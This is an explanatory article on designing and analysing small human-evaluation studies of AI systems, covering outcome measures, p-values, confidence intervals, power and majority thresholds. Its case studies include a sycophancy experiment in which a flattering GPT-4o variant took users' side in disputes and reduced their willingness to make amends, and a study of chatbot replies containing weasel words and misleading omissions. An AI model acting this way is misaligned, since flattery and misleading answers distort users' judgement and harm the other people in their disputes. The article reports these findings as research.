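# Outcome measures and statistical design in small human-evaluation studies of AI systems

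## What a small human-evaluation study is

In a human-evaluation study of an AI system, people judge the system's outputs, such as chatbot answers, summaries, stories or plans, and researchers combine the judgements into a result. The result may be the share of outputs that readers approved, an average score, or the rate at which readers preferred one system to another. Researchers use such results to claim that a system is helpful, accurate or safe. Most of these studies are small, with a handful of people judging between a few dozen and a few hundred outputs.

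People run these studies because cheaper methods miss much of what matters in open-ended text. Older automatic metrics measure how many words or phrases an output shares with a reference answer written in advance. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, notes that this similarity is a poor guide to factual correctness, sound reasoning or usefulness, since two answers can have similar wording when only one is true. A newer option is the AI judge, a language model that scores outputs in place of or alongside human raters. According to the same review, some AI judges match people reasonably well on whether an output followed its instructions, but much less well when the judgement is subjective or needs expertise.

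Researchers still need human ratings to find out whether an AI judge can be trusted. If those ratings are poor, a judge's agreement with them is weak evidence that it can be. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed papers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text and speech. Among the papers they examined from EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences, the share that had people and AI judges rate the same qualities was 4% in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025.

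### The parts of a study

Every study of this kind has items, raters, a question, a rule for combining the answers, and a claim meant to apply beyond the people and outputs in the study. An item is one AI output, such as an answer or a summary. A rater is a person who judges items; many papers say "annotator", "evaluator" or "participant" instead. Mei and colleagues found that, among papers that described their raters, 50% used experts in the subject, 31% used students and 13% used the papers' own authors. The right choice of rater depends on the question. A general reader can find a medical answer clear and reassuring but miss a dangerous omission. But if the question is about satisfaction, the ordinary user is a better judge than the physician.

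The question determines what raters can express. In the same survey, yes-or-no judgements were the most common form, used in 26% of papers, followed by side-by-side comparisons of two outputs (22%), scales with verbal labels such as "agree" and "strongly agree" (22%) and plain numerical scores (21%). A yes to a question such as "Do you approve of this answer?" is an endorsement.

Raters disagree, so researchers also need a rule for combining many judgements into one. Only about 30% of the papers explained how they settled disagreements. Of those, 38% took a majority vote, 24% averaged the ratings and 17% had the raters talk until they agreed. The outcome measure is the final quantity that researchers use to decide whether the system succeeded.

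Papers spell out the claim less than any other part of the study. When three graduate students rate 170 summaries, the students and the summaries are samples that stand for two larger populations. The first is everyone whose judgement the claim concerns, such as future users of a chatbot or physicians in general. The second is everything the system would produce in response to the requests it will receive in use. Adding items gives a better picture of the system's outputs but not of people's judgements. A study with three raters and 1,000 answers still rests on the tastes of three people, and adding raters does not make up for having only three answers.

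A sample can be unrepresentative as well as small. *CollaClassroom* (2025), a study of a learning platform with a built-in language model, recruited twelve students from universities in Bangladesh. They were aged 22 to 26, most were men, and all were already familiar with collaborative learning. Their reactions are good evidence about students like them, but no calculation on their data can show whether a class of 40-year-olds, or students who dislike group work, would react the same way. Standard statistical methods assume that researchers drew their sample at random from the population or assigned people to conditions at random. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, note that this assumption is easy to write down but hard to satisfy.

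### An invented study

In a hypothetical study of an AI adviser, a system that answers requests for advice, twelve raters each read the same 20 answers and mark each one "endorse" or "do not endorse". Of the 240 judgements, 156 (65%) are endorsements, an average of 13 per rater. At the end, the researchers ask each rater whether they endorse the adviser as a whole, and 8 of the 12 do. The researchers had defined success as a majority, and they report that the adviser succeeded.

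This example is typical. The study produced two outcome measures, 65% of judgements and 8 of 12 raters, and "majority" could describe either. The claim that "the adviser succeeded" is also broader than both measures, because it covers people other than the 12 raters and answers other than the 20 in the study.

### Four statistical ideas

Researchers can use statistics to judge how well a sample of 12 supports such a claim. They start with a null hypothesis, a specific statement about the population that they provisionally assume to see how well the data fit it. It usually states that there is no effect. For the adviser, a natural null hypothesis is that a person drawn at random from the population is as likely to reject it as to endorse it. Researchers can also test splits other than an even one, which is the wrong choice for some purposes.

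The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. Drawing 12 people from an evenly split population is like tossing a fair coin 12 times, which gives 8 or more heads about 19% of the time. The p-value for the adviser's 8 endorsements is therefore about 0.19, counting only deviations in the adviser's favour. Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is 0.05 or less, and 0.19 is well above that threshold.

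The calculation behind the 0.19 assumes that the population is evenly split, so 0.19 cannot be the probability that it is. Greenland and colleagues put this misreading first in their list of 25 common ones. Nor does a large p-value show that the null hypothesis is true, because the same 8 endorsements would be just as unremarkable if 60% of the population liked the adviser. A small p-value indicates that the data fit poorly with the full set of assumptions. The null hypothesis may be false, but it may also be that the raters were friends of the researchers, or that the researchers tried several analyses and reported the best one.

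A confidence interval gives more information, because it covers many hypotheses at once. Researchers can build one by testing possible values one at a time and keeping those that the result doesn't rule out. If only 20% of the population would endorse the adviser, 8 endorsements out of 12 would be very unlikely, so 20% is excluded. They would keep 45%, because 8 endorsements would then be on the high side but not rare. For 8 out of 12, the usual 95% interval includes every value from 40% to 85%. The result is therefore compatible with a population in which most people would turn the adviser down and with one in which five out of six would welcome it.

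The "95%" in a 95% confidence interval means that if researchers computed such intervals in many studies, and all the assumptions held, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Any single interval either contains it or does not. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of experiments on how people read statistics, reports that many respondents are too certain that an interval contains the true value. Even so, people who saw intervals made fewer mistakes than people who saw significance tests. They were less inclined to declare an effect present or absent, and more inclined to discuss how large it might be.

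Power is the probability that a planned study will produce a p-value below the chosen cut-off if an effect of a given size is real. Suppose that 70% of the population would endorse the adviser, and imagine repeating the 12-rater study thousands of times. The power is the share of those repetitions that would reach significance, and with 12 raters it is low. A power analysis is this calculation done in advance to choose the number of raters or items. Even studies with good power can appear to contradict each other. Greenland and colleagues consider two studies of a real effect, each with 80% power. Both reach significance at best 64% of the time, and about one time in three exactly one does, which readers then mistake for a conflict.

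### How researchers run these studies now

Mei and colleagues give the most detailed recent picture. They used language models to search 9,172 papers from the main computational-linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025 for those in which people judged long free-form text. They then coded 284 of these papers by hand for 20 details that affect whether another team could repeat the work. The median was 3 raters and 170 items, and the number of items ranged from 10 to 23,040. The adviser study has four times the median number of raters and about an eighth of the median number of items.

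Of the papers with more than one rater, 51% reported inter-rater agreement, which measures how closely raters' judgements of the same item matched. Only 9% gave a standard error, a standard deviation or a confidence interval for the human ratings. None used a power analysis to choose the sample size. The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details, although the coders had expected most studies to report 15 or 16.

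These figures come from one family of conferences, and the hand-coded papers date only from 2024 and 2025. Coders gave a paper credit for any mention of a detail, however inadequate, so reporting is probably worse than the percentages suggest. They also looked only at the first human evaluation in each paper and may have missed a better-documented one later. In a check on five papers, they matched the lead authors' consensus on 81% of yes-or-no questions, which is good enough for the broad pattern but not for small differences between percentages. Papers may also omit steps that were carried out. Some teams will have measured agreement without reporting it, though probably few did the same with a power analysis.

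A larger but coarser survey supports the same conclusion. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. An annotation task here is any job in which people label or judge material under one set of instructions, so the survey covers both building datasets and evaluating systems. Papers reported a larger share of the relevant details for tasks that built datasets than for tasks that evaluated a model's output, and the gap lasted throughout the period. Papers on evaluation more often left out how the researchers recruited, paid and trained the raters and how they controlled quality. Evaluations need the fuller reporting if readers are to trust a headline result, because a paper's main claim often rests on them.

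The survey's weak point is its use of a model to extract information from the papers. On 72 tasks that human coders had settled by discussion, the model's agreement with them was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Two human coders working separately agreed no better with each other, which suggests that many papers are unclear. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also found their papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation". Papers that mention human raters there probably describe them more fully than others do, so the absolute rates may make reporting across the field look better than it is. The comparison between dataset building and evaluation is more reliable than the rates themselves.

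Reporting rates also depend on definitions. About 52% of the papers that Mei and colleagues surveyed included instructions for raters, compared with 34% of the tasks that Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined. The two samples differ in years and in kind, but part of the gap must come from the stricter standard behind the 34%, which counts only instructions complete enough for someone else to repeat the task.

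Small panels are also common outside language research. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people judged language models' answers to medical and public-health questions. Forty-seven of the studies had five or fewer raters, including 22 with only one or two.

Studies of how people use computers customarily have 12 participants. Caine (2016), in *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, found that 12 was the most common sample size among papers at the field's leading conference in 2014. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026) reports the same number as the median for user studies of systems that let people work with charts through a language model. *CollaClassroom* justifies its sample of twelve students by this custom and by earlier findings that five to ten participants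 uncover most of the faults in an interface. That reasoning is sound for a different kind of study, one that looks for such faults. One person who gets stuck on a confusing menu is enough to show that the menu can confuse people, and the next few participants will mostly have the same problems. But when a study estimates what share of a population would approve of a system, each additional person still adds information.

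In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) cites a count of more than 400 AI benchmark papers, of which 16% reported any statistics. Arawjo also notes that proposed guidelines from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the US standards agency NIST now call for confidence intervals. But most concrete advice on computing them assumes a large benchmark, and Arawjo found almost no advice for evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

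## Choosing the outcome: approval, preference, ratings or performance

Researchers choose an outcome measure before analysing any data, and that choice limits what the analysis can show. In the adviser study, the 12 raters could only endorse an answer or decline to. They could instead have compared the 20 answers with human-written ones, scored them from 1 to 7, marked their mistakes, or followed the advice and reported what happened. The adviser could do well on some of these measures and badly on others.

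### Yes-or-no endorsement

The score for a yes-or-no question is the share of judgements that are yes, such as the adviser's 65%. How large a share should count as success is a separate decision. The share is easy to explain, but it doesn't measure strength of feeling, since a delighted rater and one who finds the answer barely tolerable both count as a yes. It also doesn't show whether people who approve of an answer would like another one better.

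When each rater gives a single yes or no, an exact binomial test fits. This is the coin-toss calculation that gave 0.19 for the adviser's 8 endorsements out of 12. When the same raters judge two systems, McNemar's test is more suitable, because it uses only the raters who judged the two differently. Suppose that 4 of the 12 raters endorsed an older adviser, and that 3 of those 4 endorsed the new one too. Then 5 raters endorsed only the new adviser and 1 endorsed only the old one. If these six raters were equally likely to favour either adviser, 5 or more would favour the new one 11% of the time. Neither test suits the 240 separate judgements, because each rater made 20 of them. A mixed-effects logistic regression can handle those, because it allows for differences in how strict the raters are and how strong the answers are.

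### Choice between two outputs

In a side-by-side comparison, a rater sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. The score is a win rate, and 50% means no overall preference. This method can show small differences between outputs that a rater would approve if judging each one separately. But the win rate doesn't measure how good either output is in absolute terms, so a system that beats its predecessor 70% of the time may still give bad advice. Suppose raters preferred the adviser's answer to a human-written one in 96 of 240 comparisons, or 40%. They could still have endorsed 65% of the adviser's answers, and a press release could truthfully report either number.

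When each rater makes one choice between two systems, the binomial test against 50% applies again. To compare several systems, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength. A system of strength s beats one of strength t with probability s/(s + t), so a system of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 three times in four. The model assumes that one ranking can describe everybody's choices, so it fails if raters prefer A to B for its clarity, B to C for its accuracy and C to A for its tone.

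The number of pairwise comparisons also grows quickly with the number of texts. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had 20 people evaluate eight texts from four language models, with five using each of four methods. Eight texts make 28 pairs. The five people who compared texts in pairs took 61 minutes on average, while those who scored each text directly took 26. Three of the five found the work tedious or exhausting, and some began skimming.

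### Rating scales

A rating scale records degree, and researchers usually report the mean. The points on the scale are ordered, but the steps between them may not be equal. A rater may go from 4 to 5 on a whim and save 7 for an answer that changed their mind. Averaging treats every step as equal, so one rater's move from 6 to 7 cancels another's move from 3 to 2.

Suppose all 12 raters give adviser A a 5, while adviser B gets a 7 from six raters and a 2 from the other six. The means are 5 and 4.5, so A wins. But if the step from 6 to 7 is three times as large as the others, a 7 is worth 9, B's mean becomes 5.5, and B wins. A method that uses only the order of the ratings gives a tie, because half of B's ratings are above A's and half are below. The means also don't show that raters are split on B, which may be the most useful fact about it.

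Researchers who accept equal steps can compare means with a t-test. The Mann–Whitney test compares two separate groups of ratings by order alone. A cumulative link model also respects the order and can estimate the size of an effect. It supposes that each rater has an opinion on a hidden continuous scale, which six cut points divide into the seven scores that raters can report:

P(rating ≤ k) = F(cₖ − b)

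Here cₖ is the cut point above score k, b is how far the system shifts opinion, and F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The model estimates the cut points from the data, so they can be unevenly spaced.

An answer on a scale carries more information than a yes-or-no answer, so a study that uses scales can need fewer people. Popp and colleagues calculated that a comparison of their eight texts would need 13 participants with direct ratings, 160 with yes-or-no questions and 187 with pairwise choices. Each estimate is based on only five people, so the finding that ratings need fewer participants is more believable than the size of the difference.

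### Error counts

Some researchers ask raters to mark each mistake in an output and then report errors per answer or per hundred words. Raters have to point to specific mistakes, which others can check. But a plain count gives a wrong drug dose the same weight as a wrong date, unless researchers sort errors by severity. It also misses errors that raters can't recognise. Evasive answers score well because they make few claims that could be wrong.

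Poisson regression suits counts and can adjust for the length of each answer. If a few answers contain most of the errors, as often happens, negative binomial regression is safer because it allows for the extra variation.

### Measured performance

Researchers can also give people a task and record how well they do with the system, for example how long they take or how many diagnoses they get right. This score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the system. It doesn't show whether the work was pleasant, though, and a person may finish sooner by doing the job worse. A proper comparison needs a second condition, usually the same kind of task without the system, and random assignment between the two.

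Researchers compare proportions when results are right or wrong. They usually analyse task times on a logarithmic scale, because a tool's effect in minutes tends to grow with the length of the task. On that scale, a rise from 20 minutes to 24 counts the same as a rise from 100 to 120. The result is then a percentage change in time, and a negative value means a speed-up.

### Construct validity

A measure has construct validity if it captures the quality the claim is about. Researchers cannot observe helpfulness, honesty or productivity directly, so they infer them from something they can record. The inference fails if the record mostly reflects something else, such as an answer's length or confident tone. Adding raters does not fix this, because it only makes the estimate of that other quality more precise.

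Researchers can check whether different measures agree. In the comparison by Popp and colleagues, GPT-4 came first and Mistral-7B last under all four methods, but the order of the models in between varied. Luminous Base came second when people chose between two texts, and Llama-2-70B came second when they scored texts directly. With five people per method, this difference may reflect the people more than the methods. GPT-4's first place also depended on how the researchers summarised the data. They picked one good and one poor text from each model and averaged the two. Other models wrote the best single texts, but GPT-4 came first on average because its poor text was decent.

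Measures can also agree because they share a fault, so it is more informative to compare a measure with something closer to the claim. Popp and colleagues compared the human rankings with each text's similarity to a reference answer and found strong correlations for the total scores. However, they had used the same similarity scores to choose the poor texts, so some of the agreement was built in. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a more direct test, in which the research institute Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee. The index may still summarize benchmark results well, but it is a poor guide to whether a model can do a particular job.

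Three research groups have each collected both opinions and a more direct outcome in the same line of work, and in each case the two supported different conclusions.

### Developers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks in software projects where they had worked for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin toss determined whether the developer could use AI tools, mostly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%. According to the times they logged, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

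Both figures come from the developers, since they also reported the time for each task. They could time a task directly, but to judge the effect of AI they had to compare the task with a version of it that never happened. Random assignment supplied that comparison. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long (forecast and actual times had a correlation of about 0.6), so their mistake was specifically about AI. The raw average times gave a slowdown of 34%. By chance, the AI group had slightly harder tasks, and Becker and colleagues estimated a slowdown of 19% after adjusting for this.

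A different performance measure would have reversed the conclusion. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast time on tasks where they could use AI. Earlier field studies that counted lines of code, commits or requests to merge code had found gains of 14% to 51%. AI can raise all of these counts without getting more work done, for instance by writing longer code that does the same thing. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) similarly reports that developers with AI tools wrote much more code, but the amount of new software they released did not increase as much.

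The developers may still have had good reason to like the tools, as some said that the work took less effort with AI. Their approval is poor evidence only for the claim that they worked faster. The slowdown was also measured on large projects the developers knew well, with the models of early 2025, and may not apply in other settings.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, but task completion time proved a less reliable measure of performance. METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. With AI, those ten took an estimated 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. But many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do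 unaided. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than these estimates, but treats the data as very weak evidence of its size.

Self-reports don't solve this problem. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents reported a median change of 3 times in their speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they had the earlier trial in mind. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) instead describes a pilot in which every participant had AI and was randomly assigned a model. People using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Nobody had to work without AI, but the result only compares the two models and doesn't show how much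 either helps compared with working without AI.

### Research ideas before and after the work

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research ideas from 49 natural language processing researchers, who wrote one each, with ideas on the same topics from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language model rewrote both sets in one style to hide their origin, and 79 expert reviewers scored them from 1 to 10. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The difference was statistically significant whether the unit of analysis was the review, the idea or the reviewer.

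In the follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote up their results, which 58 reviewers scored without knowing whether the ideas came from AI or humans.

| Mean score (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
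|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

All four scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. Reviewers' comments suggest this happened because those who read only a proposal tended to assume that the experiments would work, while those who read the finished paper could see that the method barely beat a simple alternative or that an obvious comparison was missing. The people carrying out six of the AI ideas had replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but leaving those six out did not change the result.

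With one average score per idea, the difference between human and AI ideas after execution was not significant on any measure, so the study does not show that the human ideas turned out better. The significant result is the change in scores, which combines the AI ideas' lead before execution with their deficit afterward. On the overall score, AI ideas started 0.79 points ahead and finished 0.56 behind, a relative drop of 1.35, more than half of which was their initial lead. The study is good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but weaker evidence about which ideas make better research. The AI system is also old by now, so the finding about early ratings will probably stay relevant longer than the comparison between people and AI.

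### Advice that flatters

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to agree with its users and flatter them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on its effects. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. The disputes came from an online forum, where readers had judged the person whose place the participant took to be in the wrong. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

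In the live conversations, participants rated the flattering model's responses 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again, so a study that measured only response quality would have favoured that model. With the flattering model, participants also felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, both on seven-point scales. These two effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 2.04 and 1.45 points.

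These outcomes still measure what people said they would do. In the live experiment, nobody could check who had been at fault, and a person who did nothing wrong may have little to repair. The imagined disputes avoid that problem, but the participants had nothing at stake. The experiments also lacked a neutral condition, so they cannot separate the effects of flattery and criticism. In a later version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval. They also added a third experiment, which showed the same pattern. Their conclusions were the same when they refitted the ratings with cumulative link models, which do not assume equal steps between the points of the scale.

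### When approval is the right outcome

Approval can be the right outcome to measure even when performance measures are available. Suppose a housing association uses an AI system to draft rules for a shared garden, and wants rules that the tenants can live with. The tenants' approval is then the goal itself, not a proxy for some other quality. A draft that experts admired but the tenants rejected would have failed. Any performance measure, such as the number of complaints or hours of garden use, would replace the tenants' idea of a good garden with the researchers'.

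The argument depends on asking the people affected and making sure they know what they are approving. In the sycophancy experiments, the advice also affected the other person in the quarrel, who had no chance to rate it. Tenants who have read only a draft of the rules, like reviewers who have read only a proposal, haven't seen the results, so it is worth asking them again after a summer under the rules. If raters endorse the adviser's advice, that supports the claim that people like them find it acceptable. To claim that the advice is good, the researchers would need to know what happens to people who follow it.

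### The primary outcome and the smallest difference that matters

Most studies record several outcomes, and a study with enough of them will probably find a favourable one by chance. Researchers therefore name one primary outcome in advance and base their main claim on it. Secondary outcomes can help explain the main result or suggest a new study, but success on one of them does not make up for failure on the primary outcome. Si and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that human and AI ideas would differ in their scores after execution, and they report that the study lacked the power to confirm it. Their headline finding, the drop in scores, is informative but does not test that hypothesis.

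Researchers should also decide beforehand what difference would be large enough to matter, then compare the whole confidence interval with that figure. Suppose a software team would pay for AI tools only if they cut working time by at least 20%. In METR's second trial, the interval for new recruits stops at a saving of 15%, which rules out the required benefit if we ignore the missing tasks and developers. The interval for returning developers reaches 38%, so a saving of 20% remains possible. Neither result is statistically significant, so a reader who looked only at significance would treat them as the same.

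The smallest difference that matters may be larger or smaller than the smallest a study can detect. Cheng and colleagues planned their samples around an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, which might be 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. Few people would change a product for that, and a simple comparison of two groups of 400 would miss it more than two-thirds of the time. The effects they found were several times larger, but it is still hard to judge how much a half-point difference in willingness to repair a relationship matters. Results in natural units are easier to judge. In their exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those written after a critical reply contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

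## Majority thresholds and what they establish

Someone still has to decide whether an average rating or a rate of apology is good enough. Many researchers use a majority threshold, which counts an item or a system as successful when more than a set share of raters endorse it. This reduces a spread of opinions to a pass or a fail, and readers usually hear that "most people endorsed it", which can describe four different findings.

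### Four meanings of "most"

Suppose that 13 of the adviser's 20 answers each got 9 favourable votes out of 12, four got 6 and three got 5, which adds up to the adviser's total of 156. The last row of the table uses the earlier comparison with human-written answers.

| Claim | The adviser's result | What 50% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Most raters endorse the system overall | 8 of 12 raters (67%) | The panel is evenly split |
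| Most votes are favourable | 156 of 240 votes (65%) | There are as many yes votes as no votes |
| Most items win a majority | 13 of 20 answers (65%) | Half the answers win their vote, by any margin |
| One output beats another in most comparisons | 96 of 240 comparisons (40%) | Raters have no overall preference |

The share of favourable votes and the share of answers with a majority are both 65% by coincidence, and they can differ widely. If nine answers had received all 12 votes and the other eleven had received 5 each, 68% of the votes would be favourable, but only 45% of the answers would have a majority. If eleven answers had received 7 votes each and the other nine had received one each, 55% of the answers would have a majority, although 64% of the votes would be against. The overall verdict can differ from both shares because raters don't reach it by counting. A rater who endorsed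 19 answers may still reject the adviser if, in the twentieth, it told a reader to stop taking a prescribed medicine.

The level expected from chance is 50% only when raters compare two answers. If the answers are equally good, raters must pick one, and researchers randomise the order, each answer should win half the time. Allowing ties lowers that share. If raters declare a tie in 30% of comparisons, two equally good systems should each win 35%.

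The other three shares have no comparable baseline of 50%, because a rater with no opinion of an answer doesn't choose at random between approving and rejecting it. A polite panel might approve 80% of answers regardless of quality and a strict one 20%, so the meaning of 65% depends on this base approval rate. The earlier test of the adviser's 8 endorsements against an even split therefore doesn't compare the adviser with a useless one.

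### Where the line falls

The researchers have still not said what counts as a majority for a single answer, and four reasonable rules give very different results on the same votes.

| Votes for the answer | Number of answers | More than half | At least half | At least 75% | More than 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 12 | 13 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 6 of 12 | 4 | fail | pass | fail | fail |
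| 5 of 12 | 3 | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| **Answers that pass** | **20** | **13 (65%)** | **17 (85%)** | **13 (65%)** | **0 (0%)** |

Whether the adviser passes on 13 answers or on none depends on whether the threshold is "at least 75%" or "more than 75%", because 9 of 12 votes is exactly 75%. Small differences in wording often matter this much with small panels, because each vote changes the percentage so much. With 12 raters, an answer's share of the vote moves in steps of about 8 percentage points, so "at least 70%" and "at least 75%" both require 9 votes, while "more than 75%" requires 10, or 83%. With three raters, any threshold above two-thirds requires a unanimous vote.

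A threshold can also magnify a small change in opinion. If one supporter of each of the 13 stronger answers had voted no, the adviser's share of votes would have fallen from 65% to 60%, while the share of answers with at least 75% support would have fallen from 65% to zero.

A panel with an even number of raters needs a rule for ties, and published rules differ. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, asked 2,046 people whether they agreed with everyday statements, collecting about 23 ratings per statement. They counted the majority as agreeing if at least half the raters agreed, so a tie counts as "agree". With this many raters, the tie rule matters only for statements that split opinion almost evenly. In the adviser study, it changes the majority result for four of the 20 answers.

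Whether a tie rule favors a system depends on the question raters are asked. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had ten people judge whether a chatbot's reply contained a given kind of misleading or empty language, and counted ties as yes, which went against the chatbot. In a follow-up, they asked ten people per reply whether they agreed with an AI judge's assessment, and required at least six to agree, so a tie counted against the judge. Both choices are defensible, but readers need to know which one applies. If ten raters each had an even chance of saying yes, they would tie 25% of the time, and counting ties as yes would produce a yes for 62% of replies.

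In pairwise comparisons, whether a system wins a majority can depend on how researchers count ties. Suppose a new system wins 40% of comparisons, ties 25% and loses 35%. Its win rate is 40% if researchers count ties as losses, 53% if they drop ties, and 52.5% if they count each tie as half a win. A reader needs the three original figures to see that the new system is slightly ahead and that raters often saw no difference.

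### Small margins and hidden minorities

Under a majority rule, a narrow win counts the same as a large one. If each of the 20 answers had received 7 of 12 votes, the researchers could report that 100% of the answers won majority approval, even though 42% of the votes were against.

Those 7-to-5 votes could come from very different patterns of disagreement. The same five raters may have rejected all 20 answers, in which case the adviser is useless to a large minority. Or different raters may have rejected different answers, so that each rater endorsed 11 or 12. Someone deciding whether to offer the adviser to the public would want to know which had happened, and especially whether five consistent dissenters had something in common, such as being the only raters with children.

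Using the majority opinion as an answer key also hides minority opinions. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", so Claude 3 Opus lost credit for disagreeing, as did the nine people who disagreed. Scoring people and models the same way keeps the comparison between them fair, but a model lost as much credit for disagreeing with this statement as for disagreeing with one that nearly everybody accepted.

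Nguyen and colleagues used a graded measure in another part of their analysis. If d is the share of people who agree with a statement, its consensus score is:

c = 2 × |d − 0.5|

The score is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity in either direction. The statement about showing up scores 0.14, while one on which 19 of 22 people agreed scores 0.73. The adviser's answers would score 0.5 with 9 of 12 votes, 0 with 6 and 0.17 with 5. Because 7 of 12 votes also gives 0.17, the score does not show which way the vote went, so it is useful alongside the majority label but cannot replace it.

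### What adding raters does to a majority

The share of answers that win a majority also depends on the size of the panel. Suppose that a proportion p of the population would endorse an answer, and that n raters vote independently. The probability that more than half of them endorse it is:

P(majority) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every whole number k from just above n/2 up to n

Here k is a possible number of endorsements and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n. With three raters and p = 0.6, a majority means two or three endorsements. The probability of exactly two is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, and the probability of three is 0.6³ = 0.216, so the probability of a majority is about 0.65. With 11 raters, it is 0.75.

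| Share of the population that would endorse the answer | 3 raters | 11 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |
| 45% | 43% | 37% | 16% |
| 55% | 57% | 63% | 84% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |

If every answer from one adviser would please 60% of people and every answer from another would please 40%, the advisers are 20 points apart in approval. The expected gap in the share of their answers that win a majority is 30 points with three raters, 51 with 11 and 96 with 101. Larger panels measure each answer's support more accurately, but the majority rule records only whether that support is above 50%. Two studies with different numbers of raters can therefore report very different pass rates for equally popular systems.

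An even number of raters allows ties, which can make a majority less likely than with one fewer rater. With 12 raters and p = 0.6, an answer has a 67% chance of getting more than half the votes, lower than with 11 raters, and an 18% chance of a tie. If ties count as passing, the chance of passing is 84%.

In the 18th century, the French philosopher Condorcet used this calculation to argue that large juries are reliable. If a question has a correct answer, and each juror is independently more likely than not to find it, a majority of many jurors will almost always be right. The vote is useful in that case because it amplifies each juror's small advantage. Matters of taste, however, have no correct answer. If 40% of people dislike a response and the rest like it, the 40% have made no mistake, but the majority of a 101-person panel will almost always favor the response, and the verdict will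 not reflect their dislike.

The majority of a small panel often differs from the majority of the population it is drawn from. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful election-related posts on social media, used the majority vote of three crowd workers as the correct label for each post. If 60% of such workers would call a post satire, a panel of three will label it as something else about 35% of the time. The votes of language models matched the human labels well for clearly defined categories but less well for satire. Some of that mismatch may come from human labels that would have been different with another three workers.

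The formula assumes that raters vote independently. Raters recruited from one research group may share tastes and make the same mistakes, which makes their majority less informative than a majority of the same number of independent raters. The formula also describes one answer at a time, but a system's answers vary in popularity, and its pass rate depends on how many of them have support close to the threshold.

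### Keeping only the clear cases

Some researchers use a much higher threshold to decide which items to analyse. Liang and colleagues did this when they checked an AI judge against people. They tested 30 chatbot replies for four faults: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and true statements that mislead by omission. Ten people judged each reply for each fault, which took 1,200 participants. The AI judge matched the human majority on 70% to 90% of the replies, depending on the fault, and on every item where at least 80% of the raters agreed with one another.

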